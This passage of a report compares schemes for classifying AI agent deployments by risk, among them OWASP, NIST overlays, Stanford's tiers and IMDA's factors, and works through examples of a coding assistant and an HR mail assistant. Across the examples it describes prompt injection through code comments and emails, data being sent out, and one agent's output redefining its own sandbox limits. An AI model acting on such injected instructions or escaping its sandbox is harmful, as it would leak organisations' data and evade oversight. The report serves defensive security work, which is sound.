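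An organisation places each agent on the grid and checks the cell's colour. Green means that governance matches the deployment, yellow means that the security team may not see everything, and red means that the deployment exceeds what the controls can handle. Ariel Fogel, one of the report's leaders, told the launch audience not to operate in the red cells. When the match is poor, OWASP recommends either building better controls or reducing the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough.

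The full grid appears to be larger. *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026), from the security vendor Cycode, lists nine adoption types and five governance levels, or 45 cells. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* also describes a fifth governance level, where controls adjust continuously. The three additional types probably cover the multi-agent and federated systems that Infosecurity Magazine mentions but does not define.

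The types AT0 to AT5 mix ownership, approval and capability, so their numbers don't form a ladder. An agent that the shop's engineers built to run code is both AT4 and AT5. A coding tool that nobody approved is AT0, and it becomes AT4 when the security team approves it, even if nothing technical changes. AT0 isn't the safest type either. The Context.ai account behind the Vercel breach would probably have been AT0, since Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. The grid does consider whether this particular organisation could notice and stop a misbehaving agent, which the three ladders mostly leave out.

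### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is also sorting deployments into types, which it calls use cases. An overlay adapts part of SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls, to a particular technology or setting. It can add, change or remove controls and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*). For each use case, NIST plans to assess the risks, choose and adapt controls, and compare them with what an organisation already has.

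NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five:

- generative AI, which produces new content
- predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes or sorts cases, such as job applications
- a single agent
- several agents working together
- security practices for AI developers.

Pillitteri and Vassilev divide the draft generative use case into six variants, based on whether the organisation or another company hosts the model and whether retrieval searches private documents, the web or both. Dividing by retrieval source is close to dividing by who can write what the model reads.

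Organisations cannot use NIST's control overlays yet. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The five use cases stayed the same.

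The schedule has slipped. NIST first hoped to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. It then moved the first two drafts, an overview and the predictive overlay, to the third quarter, which ended in June (NIST, 2026). Neither draft appears on the cited page. NIST planned to release the volume on agents last and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources, so the most powerful deployments will probably go without guidance the longest.

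The outline shows the level of detail to expect, but only for predictive AI. One of its worked examples is the control for least privilege. Organisations that use NIST's "moderate" set of controls already have this one, so the overlay would mainly explain how to apply it to an AI system's users, services, models and data pipelines. All the overlays assume this moderate starting point, though NIST says it may reconsider. A hospital that rates its records as high-impact would have to add the controls beyond the moderate set itself.

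The use cases can also overlap. For example, a language model that scores CVs is generative AI used for prediction. NIST says organisations can combine overlays, which is sensible but means that the use case alone does not determine which controls apply.

### Profiles

Ken Huang, who runs the consultancy DistributedApps.ai, proposed splitting AWS's scale in two because it mixes what an agent can do to data with how independently it works (*Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, 2025). An agent that monitors millions of records continuously and unprompted but can't change them has different risks from one that can change records but needs approval each time. Huang also objects to calling Scope 1 "no agency", because a read-only assistant may still decide what to search for and how to combine the results.

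Huang uses a grid with three data permissions (read-only, write-only, and both) and three degrees of independence. Confusingly, he calls the second measure "agency", the word AWS uses for permissions. To rank the nine cells, he gives each measure a value from 1 to 3 and multiplies:

risk score = data permission × independence

Huang's formula is easy to use, but it contradicts one of his own examples. His read-only fraud detector is highly independent, so it scores 1 × 3 = 3. An agent that only writes and needs approval scores 2 × 1 = 2. Yet Huang argues that the fraud detector carries the lower risk because it cannot change anything. The values 1, 2 and 3 are only ranks, and multiplying them assumes that a step up in independence can make up for a step down in permissions, which nobody has measured.

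Huang's write-only category is doubtful too. His example is an agent that manages server configuration, and it has to read the servers' settings and performance data to find problems. He calls it write-only because it doesn't read sensitive application data. An assessor would learn more from a list of what the agent reads.

Work on computer-use agents, which operate a computer as a person would, also supports recording permissions separately. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, distinguish what an agent can observe from what it can cause. They note that an action's form does not determine how dangerous it is, since a single mouse click can confirm a deletion. "Controls the screen" is therefore a poor profile entry unless it also names the accounts the agent can use through the screen.

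A fuller profile would record data sources, data sensitivity, memory, tools, approval, network access and ownership in separate fields. The ASTELD scheme works this way, with six separate axes. OWASP's report has a similar scheme alongside its adoption types. According to VPN Central, it groups agents by what they do, how developers build them and how they interact with other agents, and it grades autonomy across all the groups.

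Sorting deployments by profile means writing more controls. Huang writes controls for nine cells on six subjects, which makes 54 sets. Adding three grades of data sensitivity would bring the total to 162. An organisation can avoid this by attaching controls to each attribute instead of each combination, but then it needs extra rules for dangerous combinations, such as private data with hostile text and a way to send the data out.

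Collecting the information also takes work. With 12 attributes, the organisation with 200 deployments would have to fill in and update 2,400 entries, compared with 200 for a ladder. Cycode reports that OWASP expects finding agents to take several quarters, because most organisations lack the tools to list their agents. Cycode sells such tools, but its advice costs little to follow. It recommends accepting an entry only if a named person can produce the evidence within one working day, and otherwise leaving it blank.

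A short scheme, such as a ladder that a manager can apply in five minutes, may protect an organisation better than a 12-field form that nobody completes. John Sotiropoulos, who helps lead OWASP's work on agents, told the launch audience that busy teams cannot use large volumes of guidance that keep changing.

### One coding assistant in eight schemes

Coding assistants are a good test of these schemes because they are common. Of 53 agent projects that OWASP tracked, 28 were coding agents, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

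Suppose the furniture shop's programmers use an AI assistant that runs on their laptops. It can read the shop's source code but cannot change it. When a programmer asks why the checkout page is slow, the assistant writes a small test program, runs it on copies of the files in a sandbox without network access, reads the result and decides what to try next. The programmer reads the final answer and makes any changes by hand.

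The table gives the most natural class for this assistant, then its class after each of two separate changes. The first gives the sandbox internet access, and the second lets the assistant save changes to the shop's code without approval.

| Scheme | As described | With internet access | With unapproved changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Level 3 of 0–3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| AWS | No clean fit | No clean fit | Scope 3 of 1–4 |
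| Gartner | Level 2 of 1–4 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Huang | Score 3 of 9 | Score 3 | Score 9 |
| OWASP | AT4 | AT4 | AT4 |
| NIST | Single agent | Single agent | Single agent |
| Cisco | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Zenity | Device-based | Device-based | Device-based |

NVIDIA's ladder puts the assistant at the top because it chooses its own steps and can loop. Gartner's ladder puts it at level 2, in the lower half, because a person carries out every change. If it only explained code, it would be at level 1. Both classifications are correct, but they would lead to different work. NVIDIA's level calls for tracing untrusted text through the assistant, while Gartner's mostly adds accuracy tests and training for the programmers. An organisation using only Gartner's ladder could easily miss an instruction hidden in a code comment.

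The assistant doesn't fit cleanly into any of AWS's scopes. Scope 1 requires read-only access and a fixed path, and the assistant meets only the first condition. Its free planning belongs in Scope 3, but systems in that scope can change their environment, which the assistant cannot do. Scope 2 lets an agent run analysis jobs by itself, which is close to what the assistant does in the sandbox, but the scope's main safeguard is human approval of changes, and the assistant makes none. Two careful assessors could therefore choose different scopes without misreading AWS's definitions.

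Huang's grid handles the combination better. It classifies the assistant as read-only with high independence, provided the assessor counts running programs without approval as high independence and doesn't count writing files inside the sandbox as write access.

The types depend on facts that the ladders leave out. The assistant is AT4 because it runs code, but it would be AT0 if the programmers had installed it without telling anyone. On a strict reading, AT4 might not fit either, because it requires privileges on the computer or in the cloud, which a good sandbox withholds. Zenity would class the assistant as engineer-built instead of device-based if the shop had written it itself. Cisco names coding assistants as agents, and the security company ObjectSecurity puts them in NIST's single-agent use case. NIST's generative use case could also fit, because the assistant produces text for internal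 users.

Internet access is the most revealing change because it adds risk without changing the assistant's class in any of the schemes. Before the change, a hostile instruction in the code could waste a programmer's time or produce bad advice. Afterwards, a program in the sandbox could send the shop's source code, and any passwords stored in it, to an attacker. Source code often includes packages and comments that outsiders wrote, so the assistant would then meet all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta. Its class stays the same because it still cannot change anything in the shop's systems, still chooses its own steps and still runs on a laptop.

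All eight classes also rest on the untested assumption that the sandbox works. Help Net Security describes a flaw in one coding agent that let the agent's own output redefine the limits of its sandbox. If a profile recorded what the sandbox lets through, an assessor could at least test that.

The shop could also work out most of these classes from a profile that records who chooses the steps, what the assistant can change, who approves changes, who built it and where it runs. It could then report a Gartner level to its board or an AWS scope to a customer who asks for one. It could not work out the profile from a class, because it could not tell from "level 2" whether the sandbox has internet access.

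## How is a particular deployment classified, step by step?

Suppose a company with 900 employees gives them a help assistant. An employee asks how much parental leave they can take, software retrieves passages from the company's personnel policies, and a rented model writes an answer with a link to the policy. At launch, the assistant does nothing else. An assessor could decide how much security work it needs in seven steps:

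1. Draw the deployment's boundary.
2. List what it can read, and who can write to each source.
3. List what it keeps, changes and sends.
4. Record whose credentials it uses and which actions need a person's approval.
5. Match this capability profile to an archetype, which has a starting class.
6. Raise the class if the data is sensitive or outsiders can reach the deployment.
7. Set the assessment depth from the class.

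The scoring rule for steps 5 to 7 is an illustration built from published schemes. It is not a standard, and nobody has tested it.

### Writing the capability profile

To draw the boundary, the assessor can trace one employee's question from the screen to the answer and include everything that can alter the model's input or act on its output. For the help assistant, that means the chat page, the retrieval software, the policy folder, the account that reads the folder, the vendor's model and the logs. The payroll database is outside the boundary because nothing connects the assistant to it. If the assistant could instruct another agent, that agent's capabilities would belong in the profile too.

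Logs are easy to forget. Stanford University's *Responsible Agentic AI* advises the university's members to find out what an agent can read and do, where it stores its logs and outputs, and who can open them. The help assistant's logs are more sensitive than its documents. The parental leave policy isn't confidential, but an employee who asks about it may not have told their manager that they are pregnant.

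The profile should list capabilities as well as product names. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) present a framework from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. They point out that several search products give an agent the same capability, while a single connector to GitHub, where programmers store code, lets it both read proposed changes and save its own. They suggest that developers declare capabilities on a simple form and that a central team checks the answers.

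The help assistant's form might look like this:

| Entry | Help assistant at launch |
|---|---|
| Model | Name and exact version |
| Reads | The employee's question and 140 personnel policies |
| Who can write to the sources | Four people in the personnel department |
| Keeps | Nothing between sessions, apart from logs that two administrators can open |
| Changes | Nothing |
| Sends | The question and passages to the model's vendor, and an answer to the employee's screen |
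| Links and images | Links to the policy site only, and no outside images |
| Credentials | A service account that can only read the policy folder |
| Actions that need approval | None, because it takes no actions |
| Owner | The head of personnel |

The service account is acceptable here because every employee may read every policy.

If a deployment takes actions, its classification needs more detail about approval. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes a table for security teams' own agents, with one row per workflow and a separate level of autonomy for each kind of action. In its example, an agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion could permanently destroy a legitimate message. Each row also lists the person accountable for the agent, the point where someone can approve or reverse its action, the remaining risk and an expiry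 date.

### Counting what is enabled

The profile should include everything the deployment can do as configured, whatever its owner intends. An attacker can use any tool that is switched on, and an agent can misuse it by mistake. Write access should be recorded the same way. If the help assistant's owner says that four people edit the policies, but the folder's access list has 31 names because the whole department inherited editing rights, the profile should say 31 until the extra names are removed.

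Telling an agent in its system prompt not to use a tool leaves the tool enabled. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends using access controls to stop an agent from calling a tool, in preference to prompting it not to.

A feature that any user can turn on should count as enabled. One that only an administrator can turn on can count as off, provided the profile names the administrator. Features planned for next year should not count, or every small pilot would need the assessment of the finished product. The assessor should record both what the account is permitted to do and what the tool can do, because the two may differ. If the help assistant's account could edit policies but its only tool reads them, the model could not change a policy, but someone who stole the account's token could.

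This approach will put some harmless deployments in too high a class, because products may ship with permissive settings. IMDA gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The owner can fix this by switching off features nobody needs, which usually takes less time than testing them.

### Why archetypes save work

An assessor could reduce most profiles to six yes-or-no questions. Can the deployment retrieve internal documents, read live services such as mail or the web, keep persistent memory, change records, send messages, or run code? These six questions give 2⁶ = 64 possible profiles. Khoo and colleagues list 13 capabilities, which would give 8,192. That is too many to write an assessment plan for each, and most of the combinations would never occur.

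Archetypes reduce the number of plans to a handful. The five below are enough for the examples here:

| Archetype | Capabilities | Starting class |
|---|---|---|
| Writing assistant | None of the six | 1 |
| Document-search assistant | Retrieves internal documents | 2 |
| Connected reader | Reads live services or keeps persistent memory | 2 |
| Acting assistant | Changes records or sends messages through fixed tools | 3 |
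| Open-ended agent | Runs code or operates a computer | 4 |

The security team writes one list of threats and tests for each archetype. For a document-search assistant, the list would include false passages, documents shown to the wrong people, and tests of the model's refusals with retrieval turned on. Anyone who later assesses an assistant of this type can start from that list and spend their time on what is unusual about the new deployment.

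Khoo and colleagues' two hypothetical examples suggest that deployments share many of their risks. Researcher searches the web and writes reports, while Vibe Coder builds and deploys simple web apps. In the framework's draft list, 38 risks apply to Researcher and 48 to Vibe Coder, which has twice as many risks arising from its capabilities. These counts imply that the two share about 28 risks from their basic parts and design, with about 10 more from Researcher's capabilities and 20 more from Vibe Coder's.

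The next step is to score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and to keep those that reach the company's thresholds. This leaves 10 risks for Researcher, which require 17 controls, and 25 risks for Vibe Coder. Vibe Coder has more partly because its company is stricter and set the likelihood threshold at 3, compared with 4 for Researcher.

If a deployment fits two archetypes, it should get the higher starting class and both lists of tests. Averaging the classes would understate the risk from the more dangerous function. The assessor should then apply a combination rule such as Willison's, because neither list covers attacks that need both functions. Splitting the deployment in two helps only if the parts have separate credentials and, unlike the furniture shop's mail and refund agents, cannot pass each other instructions.

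### From archetype to assessment depth

The illustrative rule raises the starting class by one, up to a maximum of 4, if either of these is true:

- The model can reach sensitive information about people other than the user.
- People outside the organisation can use the deployment or write text that it reads.

A purpose with serious consequences, such as ranking job applicants, should also count as a reason to raise the class. The class rises by only one however many of these reasons apply, because adding one for each would put an assistant that only summarises a public mailbox in the same class as one that replies to its messages.

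The help assistant starts in class 2 as a document-search assistant. It can retrieve only policies, and only employees can use it or edit its sources, so it stays there. The sensitive questions in its logs do not raise the class, because the model cannot retrieve them, but they do add a check to the plan. The hours below are guesses, in person-hours:

| Work | What it covers | Hours |
|---|---|---|
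| Desk review | The profile, the vendor's documentation and an interview with the owner | 3 |
| Threat modelling | One 90-minute session with four people | 6 |
| Configuration and permission review | The folder's access list, the service account and access to the logs | 4 |
| Targeted tests | A false passage in a test copy, a request for a restricted file, an outside image and some harmful requests | 5 |
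| Report | Findings and a decision by the owner | 2 |
| Total | | 20 |

A class 1 deployment would need only the desk review. A class 3 deployment would also need about a week of adversarial testing, and a class 4 deployment at least two weeks, with continuous monitoring after launch.

Some published schemes multiply scores instead of starting from archetypes. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), the industry group gives this formula:

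system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

*Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* multiplies four factors, each scored from 1 to 4, and classifies a total of 1 to 6 as low, 7 to 24 as medium and 25 or more as high. The Alliance's examples range from a content helper that scores 1 to an agent that scores 48 because it can change access rights in live systems. Because the scores are multiplied, small disagreements between assessors can change the classification. An agent with scores of 2, 3, 3 and 3 gets 54, which is high. If a second assessor gives it 2 instead of 3 for both autonomy and permission, it gets 24, which is medium.

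Another approach is to require several conditions at once for a light assessment. *AI Risk Assessment Template*, which refers to US financial rules, allows a one-page checklist only if the weighted score is 1.5 or less, there are at most 10 users, no customers use the agent and it cannot reach regulated data. A deployment that can reach regulated data therefore needs a fuller assessment, even if its average score is low. The help assistant has 900 users, so it would not qualify even if it met the other conditions. This seems harsh for a tool that relays policies to people who are already allowed to read them.

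Safeguards should be assessed separately from the class. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks seven yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether an agent has narrowly scoped credentials and whether anyone has tested it with prompt injection. A chatbot and a payment agent could both get a yes on all seven, so the answers don't determine the class. An untested filter or approval button should not lower the class, but removing a tool can, because it changes the deployment's profile.

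The illustrative rule would put the furniture shop's sandboxed coding assistant in class 4 because it runs code, even if the sandbox has no network access. If a test showed that the sandbox contained the code, an assessor could reasonably lower the class and write down why.

### A second deployment of the same model

Now suppose the company uses the same version of the model to answer messages that job applicants, former employees and current staff send to the personnel department's mailbox. The assistant reads each message, looks up earlier ones and sends a reply without waiting for approval.

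IMDA's framework offers a useful way to compare the two deployments. The IMDA version of January 2026 lists five factors that affect how bad a failure would be and three that affect how likely it is:

| Factor | Help assistant | Mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Impact: tolerance of error in this use | Employees can check the linked policy | A wrong reply goes out in the company's name |
| Impact: sensitive data | Policies only | CVs, sick notes and pay queries |
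| Impact: access to external systems | No outside systems apart from the model's vendor | Can send email to anyone |
| Impact: scope of actions | Reads | Reads and sends |
| Impact: reversibility | Nothing to reverse | Nobody can reliably recall a sent email |
| Likelihood: autonomy | Fixed steps | Chooses what to look up and how to reply |
| Likelihood: task complexity | One question about policy | Whatever people write about |
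| Likelihood: exposure to external systems | Four employees maintain the source | Anyone with the address can write to it |

External systems appear twice because they can both receive leaked data and supply hostile text. IMDA doesn't assign scores, so two organisations could agree on every row and still choose different depths. Its May 2026 version adds two factors that make failure more likely: reliance on an agent that another company provides or runs, and the complexity of the whole system. It also notes that persistent memory makes access to sensitive data riskier.

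Under the illustrative rule, the mail assistant starts in class 3 because it sends messages, and rises to class 4 because it reads private information and strangers' emails. It also meets all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta. Its assessment might take 4 hours for the desk review, 15 for two threat-modelling sessions with five people, 12 for the permission review, 160 for two testers over two weeks, and 29 for the report and retests. The total would be 220 hours, 11 times what the help assistant needs, even though both use the same model.

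The owner could reduce the work by changing the deployment. If the assistant could only suggest a reply for an employee to copy and send, it would be a connected reader in class 3. Hostile emails could still mislead it, but they could no longer make it send someone's sick note to a stranger without an employee's involvement, provided the screen showing the reply had no hidden way to send data out.

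Most of the time saved across an organisation comes from deployments in the lower classes. If 30 of 200 deployments needed 220 hours each and the other 170 needed 20 hours each, the total would be 10,000 hours. Giving all 200 the longer assessment would take 44,000 hours.

### Stanford's tiers and categories

Stanford University uses two classifications together. Its *AI Security Framework (AISF)* covers AI systems that use the university's administrative data, such as student and staff records, or other data the university rates high-risk, including health information. Stanford says the framework is not a policy or a mandate, but people who certify their own systems inaccurately may face discipline.

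The risk tiers, from Stanford University's *Know Your Risks*, mostly reflect how much harm a system could do:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal information, low-risk data, read-only access, no outside exposure | Search, spam filters, research chatbots | A deployment checklist, informed users and continual reassessment by the owner |
| Moderate | Analysis of internal data, support for decisions, limited tool use in set workflows | Customer service chatbots, budget forecasts | The low-tier duties, plus monitoring, accuracy tests, stated limits, a feedback channel and a person to escalate to. Administrative data also requires a separate decision process |
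| High | Tool calls that affect sensitive data, autonomy across core systems, actions that are hard to reverse | Admissions screening, financial aid decisions, medical diagnosis aids | The duties of both lower tiers, plus human oversight, an informed data owner, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested kill switch |

The second classification depends on whose authority the system uses and who receives its output:

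| Category | Credentials and audience | Main risk | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual agent | One person's account, with output for that person | Data leaving the university | An acceptable-use policy, training, an approved-tools list, single sign-on and searches for unapproved tools |
| Internal workflow agent | A department's or service's account, with output for people inside Stanford | Privileged action at scale | Narrow credentials, sandboxing, human review, full audit logs and periodic re-review |
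| External-facing agent | A system account, with output for outsiders such as applicants or patients | Legal, regulatory and reputational harm | Disclosure that it is AI, output filters, a named on-call owner and continuous monitoring |

Every deployment starts with the checklist. The person deploying a low- or moderate-tier system can then certify it and launch it immediately. High-tier systems and any system from a third party that Stanford has not approved need a data risk assessment by the privacy and security offices.

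In Stanford's table of pathways, the category never changes the result, although Stanford describes it as one of the inputs to this decision. A moderate-tier system can launch by self-certification whether it serves one employee or the public. The category does change other requirements. For example, external-facing agents need a documented threat model, and both they and internal workflow agents need quarterly access reviews.

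Under Stanford's rules, if agents call one another, the whole chain gets the controls of the highest category in it. A system that fits no category gets the duties of an internal workflow agent, or of an external-facing one if outsiders are exposed to it. The tiers are harder to assign because their descriptions overlap. For example, a read-only assistant that informs budget decisions could fit both the low and moderate tiers, and the cautious choice is the higher one.

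At Stanford, the help assistant would probably be a low-tier internal workflow agent if it was in scope and came from an approved supplier. But Stanford lists functions related to human resources among its high-tier examples, so a strict reader might send the help assistant for a data risk assessment. The mail assistant would be high-tier and external-facing on almost any reading.

### Entrust and two other companies

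Entrust, a digital security company, uses only three groups. Its security chief, Adam Dimopoulos, told IT Brew that he could not apply suitable safeguards until he had separated the kinds of system:

- For AI that handles information for the general workforce, the main concern is data protection. Employees may not put company information into a public model through a personal login, and Entrust can monitor whether they do.
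- For AI that influences production systems, such as coding assistants, developers experiment in isolated sandboxes. They must add controls to the development process before testing with live data.
- For agents, the safeguards resemble those for employees' identities. An agent can never have more authority than the person on whose behalf it acts.

The help assistant belongs in the first group and the mail assistant in the third. A coding assistant that chooses its own steps fits the second and third groups and should get the safeguards of both.

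Dimopoulos says developers used to wait too long for full company approval and can now start quickly in a sandbox. He gives no figures, but the explanation is plausible because a sandbox removes most of the harm the approval process was meant to prevent.

His rule about authority would stop a confused-deputy attack on the mail assistant only if the company treated the sender of each email as the person making the request. Otherwise the request would count as the owner's, and the owner may open any CV in the mailbox.

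According to IMDA, the drug company MSD sorts AI systems into five levels of agency, which determine the review each system gets. The lowest levels get a light review, the middle ones an AI impact assessment, and the higher ones an architecture review and testing where appropriate. By default, MSD also confines agents built into other companies' software to that software, which limits what a single unfamiliar agent can reach.

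Dayos, an automation company, classifies actions within a single deployment. It scored each type of IT support request for the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests by itself, with audits every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos puts password resets in the automatic group because it considers them fully reversible. However, if an attacker posing as an employee obtains a new password, changing it again doesn't reverse the exposure of any data the attacker has already read.

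## Do assessors agree on the class, and does the class predict harm?

A classification scheme is reliable if different assessors give the same deployment the same class. It is valid, in the sense used here, if deployments in higher classes have more or worse incidents. Two assessors might read the same description of the company's mail assistant and put it in different classes. Even if they agree on class 4, they might be wrong to expect more trouble from it than from a class 2 deployment. Assessors can agree almost perfectly on classes that have no relation to incidents, such as classes based on the first letter of a deployment's name.

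### The CSET experiment

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) reports a fairly large test of reliability from 2020, before agents built on language models were common. The test compared four schemes that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had developed jointly with the OECD and the US Department of Homeland Security. The 361 respondents, recruited through Amazon's online job marketplace Mechanical Turk, made 1,831 classifications. They read short descriptions of systems such as a missile defence system, a credit scorer and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, then rated each one under a single scheme.

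Three of the schemes had two dimensions, autonomy and impact, and differed mainly in how they described autonomy. One used "high", "medium", "low" and "none", and another used "significant", "some" and "minimal". The third used "action", "decision" and "perception", according to what the system does without a person. The fourth scheme had nine dimensions. Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of respondents chose the same level, and accurate if at least 65% chose the level a few experts had settled on.

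Respondents agreed about impact much more than about autonomy. With the "action, decision, perception" labels, they rated impact consistently for five of eight systems and autonomy for only two. The nine-dimension scheme did about as well on those two dimensions. Agreement between pairs of respondents ranged from 94% on the missile defence system's impact to 28% on the autonomy of a search-and-rescue detector. The 28% came from the scheme with four autonomy levels, where random choices would agree 25% of the time.

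Expertise may not help much. Eleven US government officials matched the experts on 58% of their ratings, compared with 52% for the online respondents. Both groups were less consistent about autonomy than about impact. The experts sometimes disagreed with each other, so their answers are an imperfect standard. Widespread agreement among respondents did not guarantee accuracy either. Under the nine-dimension scheme, 76% of them rated a drug-interaction predictor's autonomy as medium, while the experts rated it as low.

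Respondents were significantly more accurate when they had a rubric, a one-page summary of the levels. Without it, they matched the experts on only 43% of ratings. Aiken also credits the descriptive labels with improving accuracy, although average accuracy was similar with the labels "significant, some, minimal". Ratings varied more when a description did not include a specific use.

We can't infer much about today's agents from the percentages. But the difficulty with autonomy is a problem for ladders such as NVIDIA's and AWS's, which rely heavily on autonomy.

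### Newer evidence on agents

ASTELD, the six-axis scheme for agent platforms, has not had a comparable test. In *ASTELD*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) classified eight platforms themselves from public documents and report no independent raters. Each platform received a different profile. Li and colleagues count this in the scheme's favour, but it is a weak test because the axes allow 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 6,400 profiles. The profiles of n8n and Dify differ only in how the platforms connect to tools, and a second rater might well have put both in the same category. Li and colleagues leave to future work whether independent raters agree and whether the profiles predict incidents.

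In some newer studies, raters agreed closely about autonomy. To judge their results fairly, it helps to subtract the agreement that would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa does:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If two assessors each label 90% of deployments "low risk" at random, they will agree 82% of the time, but κ will be 0. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two researchers separately rated autonomy in 139 reported incidents, and κ was 0.95. They used only two levels, depending on whether a person was involved in each step, and they had helped write the definitions. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), researchers reached 0.94 on a five-level scale, but they were sorting developers' written answers about autonomy,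 so every rater had the same complete evidence.

Experts agree less when they have to estimate something. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI specialists rated how far AI could automate various work tasks. Their agreement was 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, even though the researchers arranged extra reviews where ratings were far apart.

Language models can also act as raters, though their ratings depend on the evidence they are shown. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used them to grade how well developers had engineered 30 publicly available agents. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results were the same. When the researchers changed which files the models saw, only 11 of 22 results were the same. Even the agreement on repeated evidence is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because 17 of the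 18 agents that received a grade got the same one.

None of these studies had several security assessors classify the same real deployments, the test an organisation would most want. Together, they suggest that assessors can agree well if they have few classes, shared definitions and the same evidence, but an owner filling in a form alone may have none of these.

### What incident collections can show

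Even perfect agreement would not show that higher classes are more dangerous. Public collections of AI incidents look like the obvious place to check. Wang and colleagues drew 695 incidents from two of them, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They rated 453 as low autonomy and 242 as high. It would be a mistake to conclude that low-autonomy systems are more dangerous, because the number of recorded incidents in a class depends on three things:

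recorded incidents = D × r × p

D is the number of deployments in the class, r is the average number of incidents per deployment over the period, and p is the chance that an incident gets into the collection. Whether a classification is valid depends on r, but the collections give only the number of recorded incidents, which also depends on D and p.

If the two groups had equal D and p, low-autonomy systems would have nearly twice the incident rate of high-autonomy ones. If there were ten low-autonomy systems for every high-autonomy one, high-autonomy systems would have more than five times the rate of low-autonomy ones. Nobody knows the true ratio, and it has changed over the decade the incidents cover because most high-autonomy systems are recent.

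Incidents probably also differ in how likely they are to be recorded. Journalists can report a public chatbot's insults more easily than a mistake that a company catches and keeps quiet. Wang and colleagues' search also missed some incidents. They checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which implies about 230 missing incidents in all. The collections don't record autonomy, approval steps or whether anyone could undo the damage, so the researchers had to infer autonomy from news reports.

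Incident collections are better at showing what kinds of failure occur. Wang and colleagues identified 12 kinds, and all of them appeared at both levels of autonomy, so a system in a low class can still fail. Of the 60 incidents in which people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, 54 involved high autonomy. This is partly true by definition, because systems in the high-autonomy group act without a person at each step. Of 54 cases of unhealthy dependence on an AI system, some of which ended in suicide, 49 involved low autonomy. Security classifications are not designed to predict that kind of harm, so a fair test of them would count only security incidents.

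Teleport (2026), which sells access controls, commissioned interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders. The survey included organisations without incidents, so it comes closer to measuring incident rates than data drawn only from incidents. Organisations whose AI systems had excessive permissions reported a 76% incident rate, compared with 17% for those that limited AI to the permissions each task needed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, access predicted incidents better than industry or maturity did.

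This fits the argument for classifying by capability, but it is weak evidence. The leaders judged their own organisations, and someone who has just had an incident is more likely to decide that permissions were excessive. Teleport's overall figure of 59% includes organisations that only strongly suspected an incident, and the two rates may include them too. The survey also compared whole organisations, so it can't show which of a company's deployments caused the incidents.

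### Whether tiered assessment reduces incidents

There is even less evidence that matching assessment depth to class prevents harm. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, was asked about organisations that use detailed technical controls and those that rely on broader governance. He acknowledged that large long-term studies comparing organisations' incident rates do not yet exist. Comparing tiered and uniform assessment would need the same kind of study. Koyejo co-founded Virtue AI, which has published a case study of structured AI security controls, so he had a commercial reason to mention better evidence if he knew of any.

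In the same article, Nancy Wang, the chief technology officer of 1Password, recommends continuous adversarial testing for agents that can reach sensitive data or live systems, and periodic sampling for the rest. The advice is reasonable, but she gives no figures for how well it works. Gartner predicts that 40% of enterprises will demote or retire autonomous agents by 2027, but a forecast shouldn't count as evidence either. Even if it comes true, an enterprise could demote an agent because the agent did damage or because good governance caught a problem early.

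A simple comparison of incident rates between classes could also mislead. If deeper assessment works, it will prevent incidents in the higher classes, and the classes may appear not to predict harm. Continuous monitoring has the opposite effect, because it detects more of the incidents that occur.

A fairer test would randomly choose which deployments on the border between two classes get the deeper assessment. If 5% of these deployments suffer an incident each year and deeper assessment halves that rate, the trial would need about 900 deployments in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An organisation with 200 deployments could not run it alone.

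For now, the case for tiering is based mainly on how attacks work. An assistant without a refund tool cannot pay a refund, which is clear without incident statistics. But this reasoning does not show that class 3 deployments are riskier on average than class 2 ones, or that 220 hours of assessment prevents more harm than 100.

### Modest owners and cautious assessors

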